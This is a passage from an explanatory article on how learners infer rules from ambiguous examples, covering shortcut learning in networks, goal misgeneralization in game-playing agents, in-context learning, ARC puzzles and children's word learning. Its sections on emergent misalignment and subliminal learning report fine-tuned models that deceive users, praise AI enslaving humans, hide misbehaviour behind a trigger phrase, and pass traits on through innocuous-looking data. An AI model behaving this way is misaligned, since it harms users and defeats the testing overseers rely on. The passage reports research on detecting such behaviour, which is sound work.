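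In their main experiments, they changed availability by making one cue numerically larger than the other, which doesn't affect how often it is right. They then compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data. When both cues were right 90 per cent of the time, the networks favoured the larger one. If the difference in size was large enough, the networks favoured the larger cue even when it was less reliable. For example, they relied too heavily on a cue that was right 85 per cent of the time when it was 64 times as large as one that was right 90 per cent of the time. Deeper networks were more biased towards the larger cue.

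Linear models, which only take a weighted sum of their inputs, had little of this bias. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer networks. Let a be the size of a cue and μ the distance of a typical example from the boundary between the labels, which increases with predictivity. In a linear network, the sizes of the cues make no difference to which one it relies on. A network with the most common type of nonlinear unit is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of

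a × μ

A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The less reliable cue would therefore need to be only about 24 per cent larger for the network to favour it. The derivation uses several approximations, so the direction of this effect is more trustworthy than the exact figure.

A cue in an image can be large because it covers many pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and made the circle larger. An image network relied more on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was a more reliable guide to the label. This preference for larger cues may explain why networks often use the background of a photograph. For example, sunshine affects nearly every pixel in a picture of a wood, while a half-hidden tank affects only a few.

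They found the same pattern in Waterbirds, a set of images in which researchers can control how often water birds appear against water and land birds against land. The bird was a 99 per cent reliable cue. As they made the background a more reliable cue, the network's accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background fell sharply, and far more than the best classifier's would have. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on those birds.

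A shortcut's predictivity, or how closely it matches the true label, may be hard to separate from its availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how closely a shortcut matched the label and measured how available it was to a network. The closer the match, the higher the measured availability. When data contains several shortcuts, the measure also can't detect one that the network learns later than another. Measuring availability is therefore not enough to predict which shortcuts a network will take.

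### How far hand-made ties can be trusted

These experiments separate the effect of the data from the effect of the network. In ordinary photographs, colour, shape and background are related in ways nobody has fully measured, so a network's reliance on background could come from the data or the network. When an experimenter makes two cues equally reliable, only the network's own bias can explain why it relies on one more than the other.

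A drawback of these experiments is that someone has to decide beforehand what the cues are. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no general, rigorous definition of a "feature", and that earlier studies used partly artificial images because features are easier to define there. An image of a digit next to a photograph of a truck has two obvious parts, but there is no agreed list of parts for a real photograph of a truck, and a network may use a cue that no experimenter thought to vary.

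Exact ties between cues are also rare outside the laboratory, but this matters less because networks chose the easier cue even when it was clearly less reliable. The preference for simplicity can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), it can make a model perform unequally on different groups, even in balanced data, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

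A bigger limitation is that these experiments were small and used networks with no earlier training. Hermann and Lampinen's second network had five layers and 256 training examples, many of Shah and colleagues' networks had only one or two hidden layers, and all of these networks started from random weights. If networks prefer the cue that is easiest to read before training, then pretraining should change the preference. But it doesn't fully remove the problem. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds also influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In separate experiments on shape and texture, people preferred shape much more strongly than networks did.

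### Same score, different rule

Shah and colleagues' networks all settled on the same cue. When no cue is that much easier to learn than the rest, chance can determine which one a network uses. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number from which the computer generates random choices such as the starting weights. They then gave the models stress tests, which contain cases chosen to differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice.

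Fifty image networks trained on ImageNet in this way averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point, so there was almost no reason to choose one over another by test score. But D'Amour and colleagues found that such networks differed substantially in how they handled changed images. They report similar results for medical images, language and patient records.

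This fault differs from the one in the Waterbirds experiments. If a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, training favors it in every network, and all well-trained networks should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues looked for models that fail in different ways despite equal scores. In those cases, at least some of the models do better on the stress test and equally well on the ordinary one, but the training procedure cannot select them.

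D'Amour and colleagues got their clearest numbers from a simpler kind of model, which predicts eye pressure from a person's genes. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so within a cluster of variants it hardly matters which one a model uses. The researchers built 1,000 models that differed only in the variant they took from each cluster. The models were about equally accurate on British people like those in the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on people the study classed as "non-British", whose variants may not cluster in the same way. The correlation between the models' rankings on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

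An epidemic is an even simpler example. In the standard textbook model, each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, the number of cases grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

and the early data reveal only this difference. If β is 0.4 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 again. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but in the first about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 30 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early cases from a simulated epidemic, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the computer began its search. Epidemiologists deal with this by bringing in outside evidence, such as how long patients actually carry the virus.

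Repeated training is an easy way to detect this kind of ambiguity, but it cannot rule it out. If the models disagree on new cases, the training data and procedure do not fully determine how a model will handle them, but models that agree may all have learned the same shortcut, as Shah and colleagues' networks did.

### The coin at the end of the level

The learners described so far only attach labels. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses actions and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes. Like a label, the reward doesn't include the reason it was given. Training makes the rewarded behaviour more frequent.

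CoinRun is a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents can cope with levels they have not played. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an enemy is fatal, and only the coin earns a reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can have as many as they need.

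In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. This makes the game ambiguous, because "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every level. The researchers trained the agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

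Counting how many coins an agent collects can hide its failure to seek them, because an agent running to the right will bump into some. Langosco and colleagues therefore also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), gives figures for a similar comparison. A normally trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and ran past it. Its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

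Langosco and colleagues then trained agents on mixtures of ordinary levels and levels with randomly placed coins. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and moving it in more of them helped further. The agents had only a small incentive to change, because an agent that runs right would miss the reward in only about 1 per cent of all levels if it still picked up about half of the moved coins by accident. Shah and colleagues' networks could have gained 5 percentage points by using the slabs but never did. The difference may be that a coin is easy to see once there is some reason to look for it, whereas the slabs were hard to extract, although the tasks also differ in many other ways.

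The exceptions don't have to cover every possible position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. Other games need more variety. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a gradually larger region, and the agent kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

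They also produced the effect in three other situations:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | cheese always in the top right corner | cheese anywhere | went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | reward at a yellow line | a red line and a yellow gem | went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests | a reward for each chest opened, and twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them |

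In the experiment with the line and the gem, the agent chose by colour rather than shape, as Hermann and Lampinen's networks did. This was a mistake only if the people who set the task wanted the agent to go to the line rather than to anything yellow. In the experiment with the keys, by contrast, the agent collected keys even though they never earned a reward themselves. While keys were scarce, collecting every one was a good way to open chests.

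The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the wall at the right-hand end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so "move right" is the better description. Besides the part that chooses actions, the agent has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to it. The two parts had thus learned different rules from the same rewards, neither of which involved the coin.

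People disagree about whether such an agent has goals. Langosco and colleagues use a modest definition, under which an agent's behaviour is goal-directed if assuming that it is trying to reach something predicts its movements better than a fixed table of responses does. They applied this definition to movements they had constructed in a small grid world. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 99.99 per cent for a path to the goal's old position and about 7 per cent for a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, so in CoinRun they relied on observing the agent's behaviour.

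### The influence of the starting point

If "move right" and "get the coin" always earn the same reward, the reward gives no basis for choosing between them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses such ties in an idealised model, which treats a language model as a mixture of policies, each a complete way of responding to prompts. A policy's weight is the probability that the language model responds in that way. Training changes only the weights, in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest.

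Policies that earn less than the best ones gradually lose all their weight. Now take two policies that both earn the highest reward, R, and have weights w₁ and w₂. If A is the current average reward over all the policies, then

rate of change of log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂) × (R − A)

The right-hand side is positive if the first policy has more weight and some worse policy still keeps the average below R. The policy that starts with more weight therefore extends its lead, although its reward is no higher, because the model produces its responses more often and training can strengthen only responses that the model produces.

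Suppose three policies have weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and that the first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing. As the third policy loses weight, the first gains more of it than the second does. If training continued forever, the first would end up with practically all the weight, though it would gain it more and more slowly. Without the third policy, A would equal R and the first two would keep their starting proportions. In both cases, the starting weights determine how weight is divided between the two policies that earn the same reward. Real training also changes the policies themselves, so this example describes only one influence on the outcome.

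Barzdukas and colleagues also built a small language model in which they could watch the weights change. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two ways. As "Alice", it correctly answered questions labeled A and refused to answer questions labeled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels, and at first the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

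They then trained it with reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding each correct answer. Over five runs, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its average accuracy on A questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the 65 per cent the original model scored before any of this training. On B questions, its average accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero.

Bob refused A questions, so he earned less reward on them than Alice did, and the two were not tied. The model still knew the answers to B questions, and no reward discouraged it from giving them. It stopped because the earlier fine-tuning had paired answering A questions with refusing B questions. If that fine-tuning had included a third character who answered both, she would have earned as much reward as Alice on A questions, and her starting weight would have affected how often the model kept answering B questions.

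## Experiments on what language models infer from examples

Barzdukas and colleagues built Alice and Bob into their small language model on purpose, so they knew beforehand what it was inclined to do. An ordinary language model picks up most of its inclinations in pretraining, without anyone choosing them, from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people who were sorting, labelling or explaining things. From this text it learns what people usually mean when they give a few examples. A few examples can therefore be enough to convey a common concept, but the same examples will mislead the model if the user meant an unusual one.

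Users can put examples in a language model's prompt instead of fine-tuning the model on them, and the model continues the pattern, which is called in-context learning. This doesn't change the model's weights, so researchers can use it to measure a model's inductive bias without further training.

### Reviews that fit two rules

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave ambiguous prompts to two versions of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, and either of two features was enough to predict every label. For instance, every review labelled 1 might be favourable and end with an exclamation mark, while every review labelled 0 was unfavourable and ended with a full stop. The researchers then asked the models to label 1,200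 new texts for which the two features predicted different labels, such as a favourable review that ended with a full stop.

One version, text-davinci-002, had been fine-tuned to do what users ask (instruction tuning). It classified 99.1 per cent of the test reviews by sentiment and 0.9 per cent by punctuation. The other version, davinci, had not been tuned this way and classified 98.3 per cent by sentiment.

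Networks that start from random weights tend to do the opposite and use the cue that is easier to compute. Here, punctuation is much easier because it depends on a single character. Pretraining may have made sentiment easy for the model to detect, or it may have taught the model that people label reviews by sentiment far more often than by their last character. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

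The plain model, davinci, did not always choose the feature that people would expect. In one task, the labels fitted both the genre of the text and whether one sentence implied another, which is the usual question. Davinci went by genre 88.5 per cent of the time, whereas text-davinci-002 went by implication 65.9 per cent of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 had seen similar tasks during instruction tuning. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the two models also differed in their pretraining data.

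A user might want to sort reviews by punctuation or length, so the researchers tried four ways of steering the models away from sentiment. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long". They put an instruction at the top of the prompt. They added an explanation to each example, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark." They also replaced half of the examples with reviews whose labels matched the intended feature but not the sentiment. The table shows the percentage of cases in which text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature. A figure of 50 means that it had no preference.

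| Wanted feature | No steering | Half the examples contradict sentiment | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| final punctuation mark | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |
| film site or restaurant site | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| length | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| words in capitals | 1.6 | 43.8 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 |

Replacing half of the examples left sentiment matching only eight of the 16 labels, no better than chance, while punctuation matched all 16. The model still went by sentiment on 98 per cent of the test reviews. However, the same change worked almost perfectly when the intended feature was the site the review came from.

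Si and colleagues connect this with a theory that in-context learning works partly by recognising a familiar task, and only partly by learning how the labels depend on the texts. On that theory, the examples can direct the model to a task it already knows, such as telling film reviews from restaurant reviews, but are much less effective at teaching it an unusual one. Si and colleagues also suspect that models find some surface features hard to detect.

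The effect of instructions also depended on earlier training. Averaged over all tasks and features, an instruction to use the less usual feature raised text-davinci-002's use of it by 24.2 percentage points but lowered davinci's by 2.4.

These two models are now long out of date. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) describes a newer test on two models with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each of two tasks, the researchers prepared ten examples that several rules could explain and ten that came closer to singling out one rule. They built prompts with two, four or eight examples from one set, keeping everything else the same. Both models were more accurate with examples from the second set, and the gap in accuracy generally grew with the number of examples. This is what one would expect from the counting arguments.

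### Shortcuts in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far more examples than fit in a short prompt, but they can share a shortcut just as easily. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI company Scale, compares three fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad.

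The researchers set the strength of the shortcut at either 10 or 90 per cent and tested the models on mathematics, on instructions with constraints, and on questions about documents. The models often did worse with the stronger shortcut. The preference methods DPO and KTO were sometimes relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. Preference methods may sometimes help because a bad answer can work like a negative example, but the results are too mixed to recommend one method for every task. Because the researchers tested only two levels, the results also don't show how strong a shortcut has to be before it does harm.

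### Right answers and intended rules

A model can get the right answer using a different rule from the one its teacher intended. Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are a convenient way to look for this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

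In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. The 480 puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler collection organised around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside". The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into those that matched the designers' intention, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

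In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. The models received each grid as a table of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the colour's digit, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the digits that occurred least often, which gave the right answer.

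o3 got 75.6 per cent of the grids right when it was given them as digits, with a medium amount of reasoning and access to Python, compared with 73 per cent for people. But about 27 per cent of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27 per cent of Gemini's, about 19 per cent of Claude's and about 7 per cent of people's.

The gap between o3 and people is less certain than it appears from these figures. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's right answers. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures, so they couldn't use digits as a shortcut. The researchers acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits, but nobody has tested this.

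When the models worked from pictures, grid accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. For o3, 40.0 per cent of the stated rules were the intended ones, but only 29.2 per cent of the grids were right. The model often found the rule but failed to apply it.

A model may state a rule other than the one it used, but in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers examined, the grid followed from the stated rule. The stated rule is therefore reasonable evidence of the rule the model used. It is weaker evidence that the model has a settled rule for each puzzle, because when the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, the stated rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55 per cent of them.

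In a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" but left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's accuracy fell substantially. The researchers suspect that its skill depended on the digits because it had been trained on ARC puzzles in the usual format.

### Using a rule in more than one way

People who understand a rule can usually do more with it than produce one answer. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a benchmark for newer models, adds five tests to each ARC puzzle. The model must write a program for the rule, judge whether new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid.

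GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid for 84 to 89 per cent of 400 public puzzles. These three models and two others passed all five additional tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their scores for producing the right grid. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8 per cent.

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. The researchers also started a new conversation for every test, so the model had to infer the rule again. A failure might mean that the model couldn't use its rule in a new way, or that it inferred a different rule the second time. Some models wrote a correct program and then, in another test, gave an answer that the program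 contradicted. These models can't have applied the same wrong rule in both tests, but they may have inferred a different rule in each.

The models had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers that people had made or designed, accepting between 47 and 71 per cent of them on the new puzzles. People's mistakes often come from a rule close to the right one, so they are the best test of whether a learner has inferred the intended rule or a similar one.

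Even the benchmark's designers can't always say which rule is intended. In one ARC puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, whose position determines the row's new colour. One team had written a program that made more examples of the same size. Another program allowed wider grids, split each row into three regions, and chose the new colour according to which region contained the odd cell. Both programs' rules fit the original examples. When Beger and colleagues checked the models' rules against the collection that included the second program, only about 3 per cent passed. They reasonably treat this as a fault in the test, because a solver had little reason to infer the broader rules.

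Testing each rule on more grids is another way to find out how well a model has learned it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 puzzles with three examples and ten test grids each. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, solved at least one test grid in 93.21 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17 per cent.

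The model may still have had the right rule in the other puzzles. A model that always had the right rule but had a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake on each grid would get all ten grids right only about 35 per cent of the time. But the result shows that one correct grid, which is all that many tests require, is weak evidence that a model can apply the intended rule reliably.

In the same study, the researchers trained a small image network from scratch on the three examples from each of the 1,600 puzzles. It got all ten test grids right in 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58.3 per cent, more than any of the pretrained models did with three. Qwen's pretraining therefore helped a good deal when there were only three examples, but 21 more examples helped the small network more, even though it was about 1,500 times smaller than Qwen. The comparison is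 rough because the small network trained on all the puzzles together, while Qwen was given them one at a time.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. In Qwen's middle and later layers, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced more similar activity than puzzles built around the same concept, such as "inside and outside". The model seems to group the puzzles by operation rather than by the designers' concepts. The researchers haven't established that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

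### Games without instructions

All these puzzles come with fixed examples, and the solver can't ask for another. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, removes this restriction. It consists of games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve all of the games.

The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50 per cent as the best score by a leading AI model at the release. The Foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. It measured Astra's score with its Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and is the same for every company's model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. Because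 the model was the same, the 37-point difference came from the harness.

The scores show that models have become much better at working out rules when they can experiment. They are weaker evidence of what a model will infer from examples that someone else has chosen. A player who can't tell whether a key or a switch opened a door can try the switch alone, but a model given a fixed set of ambiguous examples can't run that kind of test.

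Experiments help a learner only if they could prove it wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) adapts a psychology task in which the solver must discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. At each turn, a language model proposes three numbers, is told whether they follow the rule, and guesses the rule. Suppose it has seen that 2, 4, 6 follows the rule and guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If it then proposes 8, 10, 12 and is told "yes", it learns very little, because the answer would also be "yes" if the rule were "any increasing numbers". Proposing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, because it fits only the second.

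The eleven models in the study often proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, much like the system in Arbital's example that asks only about brightness. When told to look for counterexamples, they discovered 56 per cent of the rules on average, up from 42 per cent. The researchers then trained models to do this without being told, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of discovery task and to correcting mistakes in mathematics.

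### Insecure code and its side effects

In the experiments above, the models inferred a rule that was narrower or odder than the intended one, but fine-tuning can also teach a model something much broader than its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples, all of them about code. In each example, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

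The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, gave dangerous advice or tried to deceive the user. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model never did.

In a control experiment, the assistant's code stayed the same, but the user now asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Fine-tuning on these examples did not produce the wider misbehaviour, so the insecure code alone can't explain it.

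The original 6,000 examples fit at least two rules, "put security flaws in code" and "harm people who trust you". Only the second is related to enslaving humanity. In the control, the user wants the flaw, so the second rule no longer fits well. This explanation is natural and resembles how a person would judge a colleague who hid flaws in someone else's program, but Betley and colleagues left a full explanation to future work. Another possibility is that GPT-4o was already more likely to write insecure code for a teacher, in which case the fine-tuning would have changed it less.

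Whichever explanation is right, the connection between bad code and contempt for people must have come mostly from the model's earlier training, because it isn't in the examples. It is an inductive bias that nobody wrote down. An engineer who corrects photographs for brightness can describe exactly what she did, and someone else can check whether it suits the problem. Developers can also add preferences deliberately, for instance by training a model on written principles. But nobody can list the associations a model has picked up from billions of pages, so developers mostly discover them by testing.

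Those tests can miss what the model has learned. Betley and colleagues also trained a version in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model misbehaved widely when the phrase was present but otherwise seemed normal, so someone who didn't know the phrase could have questioned the model at length without finding anything wrong.

The bias does not always cause harm or determine a model's answers. The same kind of bias led GPT-3 to sort reviews by sentiment after 16 ambiguous examples, which is what most users would have wanted. Even after 6,000 examples of hidden flaws, about 80 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

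### Preferences passed on through numbers

A careful reader of the insecure code examples might have suspected trouble. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), published in *Nature* in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues describe a case in which reading the examples would not help. They told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that wasn't a plain sequence and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Broader misbehaviour could pass from one model to another in the same way.

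The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins, so the numbers probably don't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode. The researchers' mathematical explanation is that if two networks start with the same weights and one changes slightly, training the other to imitate its outputs on almost any subject moves the other's weights in the same direction. The student model therefore becomes more like its teacher, even in ways unrelated to numbers. To predict what these examples would teach, a developer would have to know which model wrote them and whether it started with the same weights as the model being trained.

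## Experiments on how people learn from a few examples

Children often learn a word after hearing someone apply it to two or three things. Psychologists study how people learn from so few examples by using small invented tasks in which the experimenter controls everything the learner sees. In these tasks, people rely on their expectations about which rules are likely and their assumptions about how someone chose the examples, as well as on the examples themselves.

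### The number game

In the late 1990s, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to play a guessing game in which a computer program has a rule that picks out some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few numbers that fit the rule and judges how likely other numbers are to fit. When the only example was the number 16, people judged many numbers somewhat likely to fit, including even numbers, other powers of two and numbers close to 16. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the other powers of two and rejected almost everything else. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers near 20.

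The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are all even, so "even numbers up to 100" fits them as well as "powers of two" does. Tenenbaum explained people's choice by what he called the size principle. Suppose the program draws its examples at random from the numbers that fit its rule. Six powers of two lie between 2 and 64, so each has a 1/6 chance of coming up. There are fifty even numbers, so each has a 1/50 chance. Four such examples are therefore more probable under "powers of two" by a factor of

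(50/6)^4 ≈ 4,800

If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a strange coincidence for all four examples to be powers of two.

The size principle can't fully explain these results, because it favours even narrower rules. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so it fits the examples better than "powers of two" by a factor of (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. "2, 8, 16, 64 and nothing else" fits better by about 5 to 1, but a learner that adopted it could only repeat its examples. People reject these rules because they considered them very unlikely before seeing any numbers.

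Bayes' rule combines the two influences by multiplying each rule's starting weight (how plausible the rule was before the examples) by the probability of the examples under that rule. This table uses invented starting weights to show how the calculation works.

| Rule | Numbers that fit | Starting weight | Share after 16 | Share after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even numbers | 50 | 10 | 54.5% | 0.2% |
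| powers of two | 6 | 1 | 45.4% | 99.6% |
| powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.2% |

To predict whether another number fits, the learner adds up the shares of all the rules that include it. The number 50 has a 54.5 per cent chance of fitting after one example and a 0.2 per cent chance after four, which resembles the change from broad to narrow guesses in Tenenbaum's experiment. But Tenenbaum chose the model's starting weights himself. The model describes how people combine their expectations with the examples, but it doesn't explain where those expectations come from.

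### Who picked the examples

The factor of 4,800 depends on the examples being drawn from the concept. Suppose someone instead draws numbers at random from 1 to 100 and the program labels each one "yes" or "no". The rule no longer affects which numbers come up. If 16, 8, 2 and 64 come up and all get a "yes", both rules imply those labels with certainty, so the size advantage disappears and the starting weights don't change.

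The learner can then tell the two rules apart only from numbers that they label differently, such as 50. There are 44 of these, so four random draws have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one. Most supervised learning resembles this second arrangement, since people usually collect the photographs or emails first and then label them.

Fei Xu and Tenenbaum showed in 2007 that the size principle also describes how people learn words. They used invented words such as "fep" to give adults and children aged three and four a problem like that of Quine's linguist, who could not tell from pointing alone what "gavagai" meant. After hearing the word applied to one Dalmatian, people extended it to other Dalmatians and often to other dogs, but after hearing it applied to three Dalmatians, they mostly kept to Dalmatians. Three Dalmatians are also consistent with "dog", but if "fep" meant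 "dog" and one dog in fifty were a Dalmatian, the chance that the second and third examples would both be Dalmatians would be only 1 in 2,500.

John Spencer and colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect disappeared when people saw the three examples one after another instead of side by side. In 2018, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank published 12 experiments with 600 people that reproduced both the effect and its disappearance. They traced the difference to the order of the trials. The effect depended on whether people had first met words with a single example, not on whether the examples appeared together. People were probably comparing what the experimenter did on different trials and wondering why it had changed.

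In another experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum varied who chose the examples. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked three objects from the same narrow category. In the other, the teacher picked only the first, and the learner picked two more and found out that the word applied to them too. Adults and preschool children gave the word a narrower meaning when the teacher picked all three, although the objects and labels were much the same.

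Even infants seem to consider how an adult picked the examples. Hyowon Gweon and colleagues (2010) had an experimenter take three blue balls out of a box and show 15-month-olds that each one squeaked. If most of the balls in the box were blue, infants usually squeezed a yellow ball to see if it would squeak too. If most were yellow, fewer did, as if they had inferred from three blue balls in a row that the experimenter was choosing the ones that squeak.

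### A preference for shape

A learner can use the size principle to decide how far to extend a word, but not which features to consider. Children mostly consider shape when they extend the names of objects. In 1988, Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed two- and three-year-olds and adults a small U-shaped wooden object and called it a "dax". They then asked which other objects were daxes. People accepted objects of the same shape, even much larger ones or ones made of a different material, and tended to reject objects of a different shape. The preference for shape was weaker in the two-year-olds, and weaker again when the experimenter asked which objects went together without using a name.

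Shape is a good guide to what English speakers call a cup or a chair but a poor guide to what they call milk, and children seem to know this. When Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke (1991) named a heap of a soft substance, two-year-olds extended the name to the same substance in a different arrangement.

The preference for shape is at least partly learned. Toddlers at first rely more on texture and other surface features, then develop a strong preference for shape at around 18 to 24 months, as they learn more words. In 2002, Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of a few categories that differed in shape. The children began to extend other new names by shape earlier than usual, and they also learned names for objects faster outside the laboratory. From the earlier words, they had learned what kind of rule to expect for the next one. The proofs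 about learning from earlier tasks show that those tasks alone can't justify such a habit, but it works for children because the people who teach them the next word use the same language.

### Learning from someone who wants to help

Teachers usually choose examples of a concept deliberately rather than at random. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and colleagues developed a model in which the teacher picks the examples most likely to lead the learner to the right rule, and the learner interprets them assuming the teacher chose them that way.

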